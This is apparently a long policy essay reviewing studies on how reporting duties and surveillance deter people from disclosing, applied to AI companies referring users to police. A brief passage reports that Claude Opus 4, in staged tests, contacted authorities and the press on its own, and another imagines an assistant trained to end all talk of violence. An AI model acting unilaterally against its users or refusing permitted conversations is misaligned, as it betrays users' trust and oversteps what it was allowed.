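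If untreated patients were killing more people, they should also have been assaulting more people. Edwards used the assault rate as a control instead of testing whether it rose. Assaults are far more common than homicides, so they would have made a better test.

His advice that states switch to a discretionary duty also goes beyond his evidence. The estimate for discretionary duties is close to zero, but its range easily includes an increase of 5%. The study gives good reason to take the danger of backfiring seriously, but it is a poor basis for predicting how large the effect would be.

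### Patients who kept quiet, or therapists who did?

Edwards describes several ways the laws could raise homicide. Patients might hide violent thoughts or avoid therapy. Therapists might turn away risky patients, or avoid asking about violence so that they never learn anything they would have to act on. He doesn't try to separate these effects, so even if the laws did raise homicide, frightened patients may not be the main reason.

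The surveys Edwards cites asked therapists, not patients. In 1978, 25% of therapists said their patients had become more reluctant to discuss violence, and in 1993, 60% thought patients were at least somewhat more reluctant to discuss sensitive information. Edwards points out that therapists had a reason to exaggerate, because the law exposed them to lawsuits and they wanted to be rid of it. Another survey found that psychologists had become 30% more likely to commit patients to hospital against their will, which could frighten patients more than a therapist warning somebody else.

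Therapists also seem to have been confused about what the law required. Most had heard of *Tarasoff*, but when Pabian and colleagues later tested psychologists on their own state's rule, 76% chose the wrong description. If therapists in Connecticut and Arizona believed they had the same duty, a comparison of the two states' laws could show little difference even if that belief kept patients quiet in both.

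A later paper by Edwards, *Tarasoff, duty to warn laws, and suicide* (2013), gives some support to the idea that liability changes treatment. Edwards found about 9% more teenage suicides in states with duty-to-warn laws but no increase among adults. He uses teenage suicides to measure the direct effect of reporting and adult suicides to measure a wider deterioration in mental health care. The lack of an increase among adults fits poorly with the homicide result, however, since adults commit most homicides. If fear of being reported kept violent adults out of therapy, it might also have kept out some who were suicidal.

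Dillbary, Edwards and Vars (2018), in *Why Exempting Negligent Doctors May Reduce Suicide*, studied laws that let families sue after a patient's suicide. Their findings suggest that expanding psychiatrists' liability may lead to more suicides. These laws don't threaten to expose patients' secrets, so any harm would have to come mainly from how psychiatrists respond, such as by refusing patients who seem likely to kill themselves.

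An AI company could react to liability in the same way, for example by training its assistant to end any conversation about violence. Users who wanted to talk about it would then be unable to, even if they had no fear of the police. A researcher who measured only how much users disclose would mistake the company's restriction for reluctance among users.

### A clinic where disclosures fell to zero

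Fear among patients is easier to see in a small study from Maryland, where a change in child abuse law affected people who had committed the abuse. American reporting laws look alike but differ in what triggers a report. According to *Child Abuse Reporting Laws*, some states require a report only from a professional who has seen the abused child, while others require one however the professional learns of the abuse. Under the broader rule, a psychiatrist must report a man who asks for help to stop abusing a child.

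Maryland used to exempt psychiatrists who treated paedophiles from the duty to report child abuse. By 1990 it had extended the duty to all health professionals, including those treating sex offenders (Peters, 1991, *Therapist Thwarts Child Abuse Reporting Law*).

*Effects of Statutes Requiring Psychiatrists to Report Suspected Sexual Abuse of Children* (Berlin, Malin and Dean, 1991) examined how a change in reporting law affected a clinic for sexual disorders at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore. Before the law changed, about seven men a year whom the authorities had not detected came to the clinic voluntarily, 73 over ten years. Afterwards none did. Disclosures of relapses by patients already in treatment also fell, from about 21 a year to zero. The law did not lead the clinic to identify more abused children. In the Los Angeles Times article *Effectiveness of Making Therapists Report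 All Child Abuse Questioned*, Berlin concluded that fewer abused children come to light and fewer offenders get psychiatric help.

The numbers are small, but chance is unlikely to explain them. If the clinic still averaged seven self-referrals a year, it would have a year with none only about once in a thousand years. The more serious problem is that Berlin and colleagues studied a single clinic with no comparison group. Some men may have gone to therapists in other states, or to Maryland therapists they thought would keep quiet. Publicity about the law or the clinic could also have kept men away.

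Clinicians can also reduce disclosures by telling patients what not to say. Peters describes a prominent Maryland psychiatrist who revealed that he had deliberately circumvented the reporting law. A therapist who opposes such a law might explain it so pointedly that no patient says anything reportable, though the patients might still be getting some help.

Even with these doubts, Maryland is one of the clearest examples of the loss that critics of AI referrals fear. The men had disclosed serious harm to children before anyone had caught them, and the clinic lost its chance to intervene. Germany took the opposite approach with a confidential treatment programme for men attracted to children. An AI user who admits to abusing a child and asks how to stop is much like the Maryland patients, but most users with a secret are not, because few secrets are so likely to lead to prosecution.

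### Drug use in pregnancy

Pregnant women who use drugs also risk punishment if they are honest with a doctor. By 2016, 43 states had policies on drinking during pregnancy, most of which also applied to drugs, according to *Costs associated with policies regarding alcohol use during pregnancy*. Some policies give pregnant women priority for treatment or limit their prosecution, while others allow the state to commit them to an institution or define their substance use as child abuse. Under some reporting rules, the information goes to child protection agencies. Under others, it is used only to gather data and arrange treatment.

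*Maternal Substance Use* describes how punitive laws could make patients reluctant to disclose drug use and doctors reluctant to learn about it. *The Effect of Maternal Adverse Childhood Experiences (ACEs) on Substance Use* cites some evidence from Austin and colleagues that pregnant women in states with punitive policies were less likely to get timely or good-quality care before and after the birth.

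*Association of Punitive and Reporting State Policies Related to Substance Use* (Faherty, Kranz and colleagues, 2019) covers nearly 4.6 million births in eight states. The rate of neonatal abstinence syndrome, the withdrawal symptoms of babies exposed to opioids in the womb, was significantly higher after states made drug use in pregnancy a crime, grounds for commitment or a form of child abuse. Policies that only required professionals to report it showed no such association.

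That contrast suggests that women may fear what follows a report more than the report itself. But the syndrome is an indirect measure of whether they avoided doctors. Babies can also go through withdrawal when their mothers take methadone prescribed for addiction, so a higher rate could mean more women were in treatment. States may also have passed punitive laws because their opioid problem was getting worse.

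None of these studies found a collapse like the one in Maryland. A pregnant woman has strong reasons to see a doctor whatever the law, while a man who has abused a child can stay away from a clinic for years unnoticed. Women who keep their appointments can still lie about drugs, which a count of visits would not show.

### HIV tests and names

In the 1980s and 1990s many American states began requiring doctors and laboratories to give health departments the names of people who tested positive for HIV. Opponents predicted that people at risk would stop getting tested. Their worry was reasonable, because people could lose their jobs, homes or families if a positive result became known.

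*Effect of HIV Reporting by Name on Use of HIV Testing* (Nakashima, Horsley and colleagues, 1998) compared the number of HIV tests at publicly funded sites in six states in the years before and after name reporting began. It found no significant fall beyond what was expected from earlier trends. Testing increased in four states and decreased in two, where it had already been declining.

In some of the six states, however, testing fell among men who have sex with men or among people who inject drugs, even as it rose among others. The totals did not show these declines, which occurred in the groups with the most reason to fear exposure. The study had no comparison states, so a national campaign for testing could have masked a deterrent effect.

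The null result may be partly due to people not knowing the law. *Does HIV Reporting by Name Deter Testing?* (Hecht et al., 2000) reports a survey of people at high risk of HIV, most of whom did not know their own state's reporting rule. Very few of those who had avoided testing gave name reporting as their main reason. Many states also kept anonymous testing sites open, so people who worried about giving their names could still get tested.

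An anonymous test serves the same purpose as a named one, but it is much less clear whether an anonymous AI model could replace ChatGPT for someone with violent thoughts.

### When everyone has to report

About 18 states require every adult, not just professionals such as teachers and doctors, to report suspected child abuse. *Universal Mandatory Reporting Policies and the Odds of Identifying Child Physical Abuse* (Ho, Gross and Bettencourt, 2017) used national records from 2013 to compare these states with the rest. The states with universal reporting did not have a higher rate of confirmed physical abuse, contrary to what supporters of wider reporting duties would expect.

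This comparison is weaker than a natural experiment because it looks at one year rather than at states before and after a change. A state might adopt universal reporting because it has been missing cases. Ho and colleagues also didn't measure whether parents or children had become more secretive, so we can learn little about a chilling effect from their result. It is more relevant to the benefit that is supposed to justify such an effect, since a duty to report can expose more people to suspicion without finding more of those who are in danger.

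### Victims who stopped calling the police

The people described so far feared being reported for something they had done or might do. People who have done nothing wrong can also withhold information that would protect others, because contact with the authorities puts them at risk for another reason. Many immigrants without legal status, for example, fear that calling the police about a burglary could get them deported.

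*The effect of immigration enforcement on crime reporting* (Jácome, 2022) examines what happened in Dallas when that risk fell. From July 2015 to January 2017, the federal government's Priority Enforcement Program told immigration officers to concentrate on people convicted of serious crimes and not to detain anyone for immigration offences alone. This made it safer for victims to call the police without reducing the risk to serious offenders, so a rise in reported crime would probably mean that more victims were coming forward.

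Jácome used Dallas police records, which include the ethnicity of the person making a complaint. She compared the change in complaints by Hispanic residents with the change among Black and white residents of the same neighbourhood. Hispanic residents reported about 4% more serious crimes, or roughly 1,200 additional reports over a year and a half. Based on her standard error, the plausible range is zero to 8%.

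The increase came from reports of burglary, robbery and theft. Reports of murder did not change, which makes sense because the police usually learn of a murder whether or not people trust them. Reports of assault and other non-financial crimes, which are the most relevant to violence, did not rise either. Jácome checked for other explanations and found no sudden growth in the Hispanic population and little change in the share of suspects who were Hispanic.

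Reporting may have risen by much more than the 4% average among the people most at risk. Between 20% and 25% of Hispanic residents of Dallas County lacked legal status. If they reported crime as often as other Hispanic residents before the change and accounted for all of the increase, their reporting rose by 16% to 20%. But some of the increase probably came from citizens who had been worried about a relative or neighbour.

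The opposite change had a larger effect. Under Secure Communities, which the federal government introduced county by county from 2008, local jails' fingerprint records went automatically to immigration authorities. Gonçalves, Jácome and Weisburst (2024), in *Community Engagement and Public Safety*, compared counties before and after they joined. They used a national survey in which people say whether they have been victims of crime and whether they told the police, so they could count unreported crimes too.

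The share of Hispanic victims who reported the crime fell by 9 percentage points, from 33%. Hispanic people also became victims about 16% more often, mostly of property crime. Non-Hispanic people reported as often as before. Counties with larger falls in reporting also had larger increases in crime, and Gonçalves and colleagues argue from this that criminals took advantage of the drop in reporting. Their 2024 draft estimated that a 10% fall in reporting raised crime by about 5%, but *Community Engagement and Public Safety* (2026) puts the increase at 7.9%.

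Police figures did not show either change, because the rise in crimes and the fall in reports per crime roughly cancelled out, leaving the number of reported crimes the same. OpenAI's count of referrals could mislead in the same way. If the number of violent users grew but they became more careful about what they typed, the number of referrals might not change, and the company could take this as evidence that its policy doesn't frighten users.

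The fear also spread well beyond the people the programme targeted. In a 2012 survey that Gonçalves and colleagues cite, 44% of Latinos said they were less likely to contact the police after a crime because officers might ask about immigration status. Among those born in the United States, who could not themselves be deported, 28% said the same. Econofact's *Can Heightened Immigration Enforcement Increase Crime?* (2025) reports that studies also linked the programme to fewer complaints about workplace safety and more injuries at workplaces with Hispanic workers.

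Users could withhold this kind of information from AI assistants too. A woman who finds a gun in her son's bedroom might want to ask an assistant for advice. If she thinks the company could send officers to her house, she may not mention the gun, even though she has done nothing wrong and her son is the kind of person the policy is meant to stop.

### What separates the large effects from the small ones

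For four of these rule changes, there is some evidence about disclosure or help-seeking itself. The changes differ in how much people stood to lose and in whether they knew about the rule.

| Rule change | What people feared | Did they know the rule? | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland psychiatrists must report abuse | Prosecution | Probably, if therapists explained it | Fell to zero at one clinic |
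| Jails share fingerprints with immigration authorities | Deportation, their own or a relative's | Many had heard of the risk | Reporting by Hispanic victims fell by more than a quarter |
| Punitive drug policies in pregnancy | Prosecution or losing a child | Unclear | Less timely care |
| Names of people with HIV go to health departments | Exposure | Mostly not | No general fall in testing |

The largest falls occurred where people could lose their freedom, home or family by telling the truth, and could avoid the danger by saying nothing. The effect was small or absent where the information went to a health department, where few people knew the rule, or where people could get the same help anonymously. There are few cases and these features tend to occur together, so nobody can tell which matters most.

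AI referrals share features with the cases at both ends of the table. The consequences are serious and users can avoid them by staying silent, but the risk is remote for most users and many may not know about it. For now, the best guess is that most users will behave like the people who kept getting HIV tests, while a few with something incriminating to say will behave like the men in Maryland.

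## What people did after learning they were watched

Many people at risk of HIV never learned their state's reporting rule, but in June 2013 news of a much larger monitoring system spread worldwide. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), had leaked documents about PRISM, a programme the agency used to obtain users' data from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Skype. The monitoring had been going on for years, so if people suddenly changed what they read or searched for that June, the news probably caused it.

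### Readers of Wikipedia's terrorism articles

In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) tested whether people avoided reading about terrorism on Wikipedia after the leak. He started from a list of words that the US Department of Homeland Security gives staff who monitor social media. He found a matching English Wikipedia article for 48 of the words under "terrorism", which range from "car bomb" and "dirty bomb" to "Nigeria" and "pirates". He assumed only that some of these subjects might make readers nervous, not that readers knew about the list.

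Penney counted the articles' views each month from January 2012 to August 2014, about 81 million in all. He then used an *interrupted time series*, which fits one straight line to the months before an event and another to the months after it:

views = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × month + *β*₂ × after + *β*₃ × months since June 2013 + error

*β*₀ is the starting level and *β*₁ the monthly growth before the leak. "After" is 0 until the leak and 1 from then on, so *β*₂ measures the sudden jump or drop. *β*₃ measures the change in monthly growth.

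The model estimates an immediate drop of 995,000 views, about a third of the May total. This figure is heavily influenced by the article on Hamas, whose views rose sharply in November 2012 and July 2014, when Israel and Hamas were fighting in Gaza. Without that article, the drop is 694,000 views, or 24%. Views of the other 47 articles had been growing by about 41,000 a month, but after June they fell by about 26,000 a month. The decline continued through the end of the data, 14 months after the leak.

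### Was it fear?

Views of the whole English Wikipedia also fell by 15% that June. Penney subtracts this and attributes the remaining drop of roughly 10 percentage points to surveillance. He also ran the model on groups of articles that shouldn't frighten anyone.

| Articles | Immediate change, June 2013 |
|---|---|
| 47 on terrorism | −24% |
| The 30 of these that raters found most sensitive | −26% |
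| The other 17 | about −22% |
| 23 on domestic security, such as "border patrol" | about −20% |
| 34 on infrastructure, such as "bridge" | −2% |
| 26 of the most popular | about −7% |
| All English Wikipedia | −15% |

The drops for infrastructure and popular articles could easily be due to chance. The drop for domestic security articles is harder to attribute to chance. Penney calls it statistically insignificant in the text, but his table gives a P value of 0.01. When he corrected for similarity between neighbouring months, this drop shrank to 7% and was no longer significant, while the drop for the 30 sensitive articles stayed at about 25%.

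The sensitivity ratings came from 415 people Penney recruited online. On a scale from 1 to 5, they scored how private each subject was, how likely it was to get them into trouble, and whether they would avoid it if the government were watching. They were much warier of "car bomb" than of "Nigeria". If fear caused the drop, the sensitive articles should have lost far more readers than the others. The figure for the other 17 articles isn't in Penney's paper, but it follows from subtracting one of his results from another, and it is almost as large as the figure for the sensitive ones. (One of the 17, "ammonium nitrate", was sensitive too, but he had set it aside because of one extreme month.)

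The sensitive articles had also been unusually popular just before the leak. On Penney's fitted line, their monthly views nearly doubled between January 2012 and May 2013, then fell back to roughly their starting level by August 2014. Fear could produce that pattern, but so could a temporary rise in interest in terrorism. The Boston Marathon bombing killed three people in April 2013, and a surge of readers that spring would make a return to normal in June look like a sharp drop.

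The Signpost's *Recent research* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, points out another problem with Penney's article counts, which covered only desktop computers while readers were moving to phones. His figures for the whole site covered all devices, so they can't correct for this shift. But a gradual shift can't easily explain a sudden drop in one month.

The study later became evidence in a lawsuit against the NSA by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. Salzberg (2019), writing for the government in *Second Salzberg Declaration*, called the comparison articles "inappropriate controls" and objected that the data stopped in 2014 and couldn't link any drop to Upstream, the programme the lawsuit challenged. Penney (2019) replied in *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney* that Salzberg's analysis was flawed. The objection about Upstream matters in court, but much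 less for AI, because users may also be unsure who reads what.

Penney's data are therefore consistent with a chilling effect of around 10% or a much smaller one. They fit poorly with the idea that people particularly avoided the most incriminating subjects.

### Searches that might cause trouble

Typing a question into a search box is more like using an AI assistant than reading an encyclopedia is. Marthews and Tucker (2015), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, studied Google searches for 282 terms during 2013. Some terms came from the same government list that Penney used. Young professionals at a shared office in Massachusetts suggested 101 others that would be embarrassing but of no interest to the security services. For comparison, the researchers added the year's 50 most popular searches.

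The government list includes terms that aren't frightening, such as "agriculture", so Marthews and Tucker asked nearly 6,000 online workers to rate one term each by how likely it was to get someone into trouble with the US government or with a friend. They then tracked weekly searches in the United States and its ten largest trading partners, including China, Germany, Brazil and Saudi Arabia.

Searches for terms that carried a high risk of trouble with the government fell by roughly 10% after the leak. Searches that might embarrass someone in front of a friend fell by less, and mainly outside the United States. The difference suggests that Americans were reacting to the government rather than becoming shyer about everything. On Wikipedia, by contrast, sensitive and harmless subjects lost readers at similar rates.

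The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Penney cites a version of the same paper that found a 5% fall. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) reports that an earlier version, from 2014, found a change only in the United States. The post describes the change as small but definite, and calls reports that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration".

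Google also reports each term's share of all searches, as an index from 0 to 100, rather than the number of searches. If searches for "dirty bomb" hold steady while total searches grow by 10%, the term's share falls by 9%. The comparison terms should correct for this, but Google chose them because they were popular over the whole of 2013. Some may have become popular only after June, which would make the other terms seem to decline. Marthews and Tucker's result held when they tried different time periods and controlled for news coverage.

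Some people may have switched to another search engine instead of giving up the search. DuckDuckGo, which promises not to track its users, grew quickly but had only 0.4% as much traffic as Google at the end of 2013. That is too little to matter for ordinary searches, but it could matter more for sensitive ones if the people who made them most often were the ones who switched.

Even a fall of 5% would be notable, because the searches were legal and almost nobody who made them was in any danger. Tucker saw many reasons to expect no effect, as she explained in Wittes (2014), *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*. In a poll the month after the leak, half of Americans approved of the monitoring. Most users of AI assistants are in a similar position, with little to fear and only a general idea that somebody may be watching. A reasonable first guess is that they would ask about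 the subjects that sound worst a few per cent less often.

### Changes that faded or never appeared

Penney summarises a study by Sören Preibusch that found a smaller effect. Preibusch followed searches on Microsoft's Bing and the use of Tor, a browser that hides its users' identity, from May 2013 to January 2014. People took more interest in protecting their privacy straight after the leak, but the change "faded quickly".

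This contradicts the studies of Wikipedia and Google less directly than it seems to. Preibusch looked at whether people tried to protect themselves, which takes effort that avoiding a subject doesn't. Someone could lose interest in Tor within a month and still hesitate to search for "car bomb" a year later. Bing's users may also differ from Google's.

Penney also describes an experiment by Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert, which found that the risk of embarrassing exposure online did little to change people's behavior. But participants could choose whether to accept the publicity, and those who did may have planned to behave well anyway.

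### Informers in East Germany

The NSA monitored people from a distance, and few who read about PRISM expected agents to come to their door. East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, was much closer to the people it watched. In the 1980s it had about 142,000 unofficial informers, ordinary citizens who kept their jobs and secretly reported on friends, colleagues and neighbours. After a bad report, a person could lose a university place or a promotion, and their family could be harmed too.

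Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, measured how Stasi surveillance affected people in the decades after the East German regime fell. They used surviving Stasi files to calculate the share of each county's population who were active informers, averaged over 1980 to 1988. The average county had 0.38%, with a range from 0.12% to 1.03%.

A simple comparison of counties could mislead, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers where people already distrusted the state. Lichter and colleagues therefore compared neighbouring counties on either side of a district border. East Germany had 15 districts, each containing many counties. The central government made almost all policy, but each district's Stasi office decided how intensively to spy. Neighbouring counties in different districts therefore had the same laws but could differ in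 how heavily they were spied on.

The researchers compared such pairs. To exclude local reasons for recruiting informers, they predicted each county's informer density from the average in the rest of its district and used only the predicted part. They also found that, within the pairs, later informer density had no clear relationship with voting, religion, unemployment or self-employment in the 1920s and 1930s.

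The outcomes come from a long-running survey that began interviewing East Germans in June 1990. Lichter and colleagues assigned people to the county where they had lived in 1989, even if they later moved. The table shows the estimated effect of increasing the number of informers by one standard deviation, or about 0.14% of the population.

| Outcome after reunification | Effect of more informers |
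|---|---|
| Trust in strangers (2003 and 2008) | 0.1 standard deviations lower |
| Intention to vote | 4.5 percentage points lower |
| Interest in politics | 0.26 standard deviations lower |
| Time spent unemployed | 1.4 percentage points higher |
| Monthly income of those in work | about €84 lower |

The effect on trust is small, but it was still present 13 to 18 years after the Stasi closed. Lichter and colleagues reached the same conclusion about trust in the version they published in 2021.

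The method depends on fairly small differences. Neighbouring counties differed in informer density by an average of 0.15 percentage points if a district border ran between them, and by 0.12 if it didn't. The study also measures the effect of the Stasi as a whole. An area with more informers could also have had more arrests and more careers ruined by false rumours, so the results don't isolate the fear of being overheard. The survey figures above measure trust in strangers, which isn't the same as confiding in a friend.

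### What an informer adds to a listener

Someone who thinks the government is reading their searches can talk to a friend instead, unless the friend might be an informer. A low density of informers is enough to cause this worry. Suppose a person has 50 friends, colleagues and neighbours, and informers are spread at random. At the average East German density, the chance that at least one of the 50 is an informer is about 17%. In the county with the most informers, it is about 40%. All 50 come under suspicion because the person can't tell who might be an informer.

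Lichter and colleagues quote historians who describe this suspicion spreading to doctors and patients, pastors and their congregations, and even lovers. These are relationships in which people ask for help. Unlike a telephone tap, which makes only one channel unsafe, informers make people doubt whomever they talk to through any channel.

An AI assistant can resemble both a tapped telephone and a confidant who is also an informer. When a company scans chats and its staff review a few of them, the assistant is more like the telephone, although the user may still feel betrayed by it. A model with access to email acts as the informer when it contacts the authorities itself, as Claude Opus 4 did in Anthropic's tests.

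But AI users, unlike East Germans, can identify the possible informer and avoid it. Distrust of ChatGPT needn't spread to a sister or a doctor, and it could even lead some people to confide in them again. The loss is greatest for people who confide in an assistant because they have nobody else, or because everyone they know is part of the problem.

### How people reacted to reporting by AI companies

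OpenAI mentioned police referrals in the middle of a long post in August 2025, and the reaction online was hostile. Al-Sibai collected responses for the technology site Futurism in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. The developer Charles McGuinness compared the policy to what Snowden had revealed, and thought it "not paranoid" to suspect that ChatGPT was already passing interesting material to the government. Katherine Pickering Antonova, a historian of Russia, joked about how much Stalin would have enjoyed it.

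Other objections were more practical. Many readers said that armed police often make a mental health crisis worse. Al-Sibai asked how OpenAI would know where a user was, and how it would stop people from typing threats in someone else's name to send police to that person's home. Stephen Hardwick, a public defender, worried about criminal defence lawyers, who often have to write about crimes. A chilling effect could therefore reach people whose work involves violent subjects, even if they have no violent thoughts.

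Some people blamed OpenAI's critics instead. Ari Cohn, a lawyer at a free speech organisation, called the policy a predictable response to lawsuits and press campaigns over ChatGPT's effects on unwell users.

The test results for Claude Opus 4 had caused a smaller dispute three months earlier. Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, described in a social media post how the model had tried to contact the press and regulators. He deleted the post after others took it to describe ordinary use rather than staged tests. Some people who saw it probably never learned of the correction.

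In 2026 the plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits made the opposite complaint, that OpenAI had told the police too little. A user who followed that story but missed the Florida arrest might conclude that AI companies hardly ever report anyone.

Anger online is weak evidence of a chilling effect. None of the people Al-Sibai quotes says they have started withholding information from ChatGPT. Futurism chose striking comments, and people who post publicly about surveillance may not be typical of those who confide in a chatbot.

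### Why growing user numbers can't settle the question

ChatGPT kept growing after August 2025, but the news may still have made some users less candid. Most people use it for things that no police force would care about, and growth in their numbers can hide that change.

| | Before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 100 million | 130 million |
| Share who mention violent thoughts | 0.10% | 0.08% |
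| Number who mention them | 100,000 | 104,000 |

A fifth of those who would have mentioned violent thoughts now keep quiet, but the number of users and the number of such conversations have both risen. Even if all 100,000 had closed their accounts, the service would have lost only 0.1% of its users, a loss nobody would notice during rapid growth.

The share of users who raise the subject can mislead in the opposite direction. If the 30 million new users want help only with homework and spreadsheets, the share drops from 0.10% to 0.08% even if fear stops nobody from raising the subject.

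In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. People were therefore still raising the subject two months after the statement about the police, but a single estimate can't show whether more would have done so without that statement. OpenAI had also said that it wasn't referring self-harm cases to the police.

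A better study would follow the same accounts for several months before and after August 26, 2025. Software could sort their conversations by subject without anyone reading them. The researchers would then compare conversations about violence towards others, which can lead to a referral, with conversations about equally private subjects that can't, such as grief or debt. If people became more guarded only about violence, growth in the number of users couldn't explain it. As another check, the researchers could compare countries where the story received heavy coverage with countries where it received little.

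The Wikipedia study shows how the results could still be misleading. OpenAI had replaced ChatGPT's main model less than three weeks before the statement, and if the new model responded differently to violent messages, that could change what people wrote next. News about referrals also attracts people who type threats just to see what happens, much as the war in Gaza brought new readers to the article on Hamas. Their messages could hide a decline in threats from people who mean them. Others might keep talking but use vaguer words that the software doesn't recognise.

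The Snowden story broke in a single week, but users have learned about AI referrals gradually, some from the statement in 2025, others from Tumbler Ridge or the Florida arrest, and many not at all. If people become more careful at different times, the overall change is gradual and may look like an ordinary trend. Researchers would have to find out when each user first heard about referrals. They could ask a sample of users and, with their permission, link the answers to their past conversations, but those most afraid of being reported would probably refuse.

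## Patients, victims and pilots who hid problems for fear of a report

Researchers without access to a company's records can still ask people why they hid something serious from a doctor, a therapist or a friend. Unlike most participants in the experiments on confidentiality warnings, these people had a real secret and had to decide whether to reveal it. But they are explaining that decision afterwards, and the reason they remember may not be the one that mattered at the time.

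### Suicidal patients and the fear of hospital

Between 2014 and 2016 a team at Columbia University advertised a "survey on psychotherapy" on Craigslist. The 1,345 people who completed it were in therapy or had been within the past year. *Concealment of Suicidal Ideation in Psychotherapy* (Blanchard, 2017) analysed the answers of 107 who had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapist and were willing to explain why. Four in five of these respondents were women, and the group's average age was 31.

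In their own words, 73% named a practical consequence outside therapy, and 52% specifically mentioned being forced into a psychiatric hospital. Fewer worried about medication (11%), about family, friends or colleagues finding out (8%), or about their work or studies (4%). *It is never okay to talk about suicide* (Blanchard and Farber, 2020) gives a similar figure of 70% for 66 people from the same project.

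Many of them probably overestimated the danger. About a fifth of the 107 said they had kept quiet about their suicidal thoughts because they were unlikely to act on them, but most of this group also feared consequences such as hospitalization. Others were afraid because of past experience. One had spent time in a psychiatric hospital after threatening suicide as a child, found it traumatic, and had told nobody about such thoughts since.

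Blanchard concludes that clients who don't know what triggers a hospital stay avoid the subject and hide even mild thoughts, much as economic models of vague rules predict. *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support*, a 2026 study of young adults, describes a student who had moved to another state for university and was "very hesitant" to be honest with a counsellor, partly because they didn't know the reporting laws there.

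Blanchard also asked 64 of the concealers what their therapist could do to make honesty easier. Twenty wanted a promise that the therapist wouldn't report them, which a therapist with a legal duty to act can't honestly make. Eight wanted to know beforehand what would trigger a report, which such a therapist could explain. Four wanted a say in the decision, and 13 said there was nothing their therapist could do.

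### Shame, burden and not being understood

Later in the survey, 60 of these people chose their reasons from a list. So did 612 others who had hidden something else from their therapist, such as drug use or infidelity.

| Reason for dishonesty | Suicidal thoughts, own words (107 people) | Suicidal thoughts, from a list (60) | Other secrets, from a list (612) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical consequences | 73% | 73% | 14% |
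| Embarrassment or shame | 16% | 62% | 61% |
| Not wanting to distract from other topics | 17% | 23% | 27% |
| Therapist would be upset, hurt or disappointed | 9% | 18% | 16% |

Shame looks like a minor reason when people had to name their own reasons and a major one when they chose from a list. Some may have been too ashamed to mention it or thought it too obvious, while others may have ticked it on the list even though it played little part. The figure for practical consequences was the same in both formats, which makes it easier to believe. But at least 21 of the 60 people must have ticked both shame and practical consequences, so many would still have had a reason to keep quiet without the threat of hospital.

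In larger surveys, shame is the most common reason for hiding problems. For *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats*, Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2019) surveyed 4,510 American adults in two online samples, one limited to people aged 50 or over. In both samples, more than a third of those who had ever had suicidal thoughts had hidden them from a clinician. The researchers pooled the reasons people gave for hiding suicidal thoughts, depression, abuse and sexual assault. Embarrassment played a part in more than 70% of cases, fear of a judgement or lecture in 53% to 66%, and a wish to avoid a difficult next step, such as taking medication or seeing a therapist, in 51% to 62%. More than half didn't want the information in their medical record. This last reason is the closest to fear of a report, though an entry in a medical record is very different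 from a call to the police.

Peterkin, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Rates and Reasons for Concealing Suicidal Ideation From Clinicians*, studied 6,770 adults in 12 countries who had ever thought about suicide. The share who had concealed this from a clinician ranged from 7% in Taiwan to 48% in the United States. Their most common reason, at 36%, was a category the researchers called "negative internal experiences". The high American figure can't simply be attributed to American hospitals or reporting laws, because people can only conceal something from a clinician if they see one, and access to mental health care varies between countries.

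Confidentiality seems to matter more to young people. *Non-disclosing youth* surveyed 513 Australians aged 16 to 25 who had had suicidal thoughts and been in therapy. According to Life in Mind's summary of the study, *Non disclosing youth*, 39% had never told their clinician about these thoughts. The most common listed reason, chosen by 133 people, was concern that the clinician wouldn't keep the information confidential. That is 26% of the whole sample, or about two-thirds of those who hadn't told their clinician if only they answered the question. Some were probably worried about their parents finding out, rather than the authorities.

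People's worries also seem to depend on who is listening. A friend, for example, can't usually have anyone committed to a hospital. Blanchard cites an earlier survey in which only 7% of college students who had hidden suicidal thoughts from other people in general mentioned repercussions. Among 2,952 users of a mental health app who had suicidal thoughts, 56% had told somebody, and the main reason the others gave for not doing so was that people wouldn't understand.

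Fear of being a burden came up less often. Seven of Blanchard's 107 concealers wanted to avoid upsetting their families, and one wanted to spare the therapist's feelings. *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems*, a 2026 analysis of 90 TikTok videos, found 31 that presented disclosure as leading to punishment. Another 28 were about managing other people's feelings and impressions, and only four were about feeling like a burden. But people who post such videos aren't typical patients, and frightening stories about hospitals probably attract more viewers than stories about guilt.

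An AI assistant could remove several of these reasons for hiding problems. Users don't need to spare its feelings, and people who thought a virtual interviewer was only software were less afraid of its judgement. Fear of a report might then account for a larger share of the remaining reluctance. If a company is known for calling the police, its assistant could lose part of its advantage over a human listener.

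### When there was nothing to disclose

Some patients stay silent for reasons unrelated to fear. Richards and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Why Patients May Not Report Suicidal Ideation*, used medical records from the health care provider Kaiser Permanente in Washington State to identify 42 patients who had reported no thoughts of self-harm on a routine questionnaire and then attempted suicide within 60 days. They interviewed 26 of these patients, most of them within two months of the attempt.

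Many said they had answered truthfully, because they weren't suicidal when they filled in the form. Ten had been drinking at the time of the attempt, and several described attempts they hadn't planned. Others had hidden their thoughts because they feared stigma, an overreaction or losing control of what happened next. One imagined that staff would "send off a whole bunch of sirens" and didn't know whether the therapist would call his wife.

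Confidentiality could have helped only the second group. The same is probably true of violence. Someone who attacks on impulse may have had no plan to confide a week earlier, so neither a promise of secrecy nor a referral policy would change what that person tells an assistant.

People who do speak may still leave out the most important part. *I just held it to myself*, a 2026 interview study of people who were suicidal during pregnancy or after giving birth, quotes a participant who told her therapist about her suicidal thoughts but withheld her intent and plan for fear of being hospitalised. If AI users do the same, a reviewer will see worrying thoughts but no sign of imminent danger, and may reasonably close the case.

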